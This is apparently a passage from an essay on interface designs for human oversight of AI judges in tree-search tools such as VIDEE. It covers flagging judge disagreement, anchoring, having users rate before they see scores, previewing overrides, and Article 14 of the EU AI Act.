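An interface could show where the AI judges disagree. Each criterion score in VIDEE is the average of ratings from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 give the same average as 5, 5 and 2, but the second set suggests that one model has detected a problem or made an error. Lee and colleagues don't describe any display of the separate ratings.

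Suppose 24 of the 240 scores are wrong, and the judges disagree strongly on 60% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones. The interface would flag about 36 scores, 14 of them wrong. Checking these at ten seconds each would take the user six minutes, compared with 40 minutes for the whole tree, but the user would miss the other ten errors.

The benefit of flagging scores on which the judges disagree depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they disagreed on only 20% of the wrong scores, the interface would flag about 27 scores, and only five of those would be wrong. Users might also assume that all unflagged scores are correct. Checking a few of them at random would reduce this risk. Any threshold for flagging needs testing on real searches, since EvoMaestro's default was too high to flag the improvements in its own case study.

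Another option is to ask for the user's rating before showing the judges'. VIDEE displays its scores on a scale from red to green, so users see the judges' opinion before they have formed their own. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw the number 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

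In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Pang and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. One asked people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design improves oversight.

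Hippo also encourages people to think about a model's assumptions, but its effect on caution was mixed. Seven participants were more cautious about the final answer than they were with plain text, seven were less cautious, and two were about the same. One of the less cautious participants said that working through the reasoning made them trust the answer to reflect their feedback.

Rating every step first would take too long, but a small sample could be useful. Rating the importance of ten randomly chosen steps, at ten seconds each, would take a user less than two minutes. The interface could then show how often the judges agreed with the user. Ten steps give only a rough estimate. If the judges agreed with the user on nine of them, the true agreement rate could still be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

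An interface could also show what an override would change before the user confirms it. In the earlier example, the same override redirected the search to branch B when branch A had six visits, but not when it had 60. The program can calculate this in advance, so in the larger tree it could show that the next expansion would still be under A. The user could then pick B by hand.

One drawback is that users might adjust a score until the preview shows the result they want. The score would then no longer reflect how good the step is, but the judges might still receive it as an example for later ratings.

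The effect of a written explanation on the judges is harder to predict, but the program could measure it by having them rate a sample of existing steps again. Ten steps would cost at most about 2.5 cents. The interface could then list the scores that changed. If the judges had applied the explanation too widely, the user could reword it before the search continued.

AMBIPOM's users also wanted to see the effects of their revisions, and one asked for a visual comparison of the plan before and after a revision. Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning that relate to each sentence of the final answer, but Pang and colleagues warn that these links are based on similar meaning and don't show what caused the model to write the sentence. Recalculating the search with and without the new score would give firmer evidence of an override's effect.

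### The legal standard

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).
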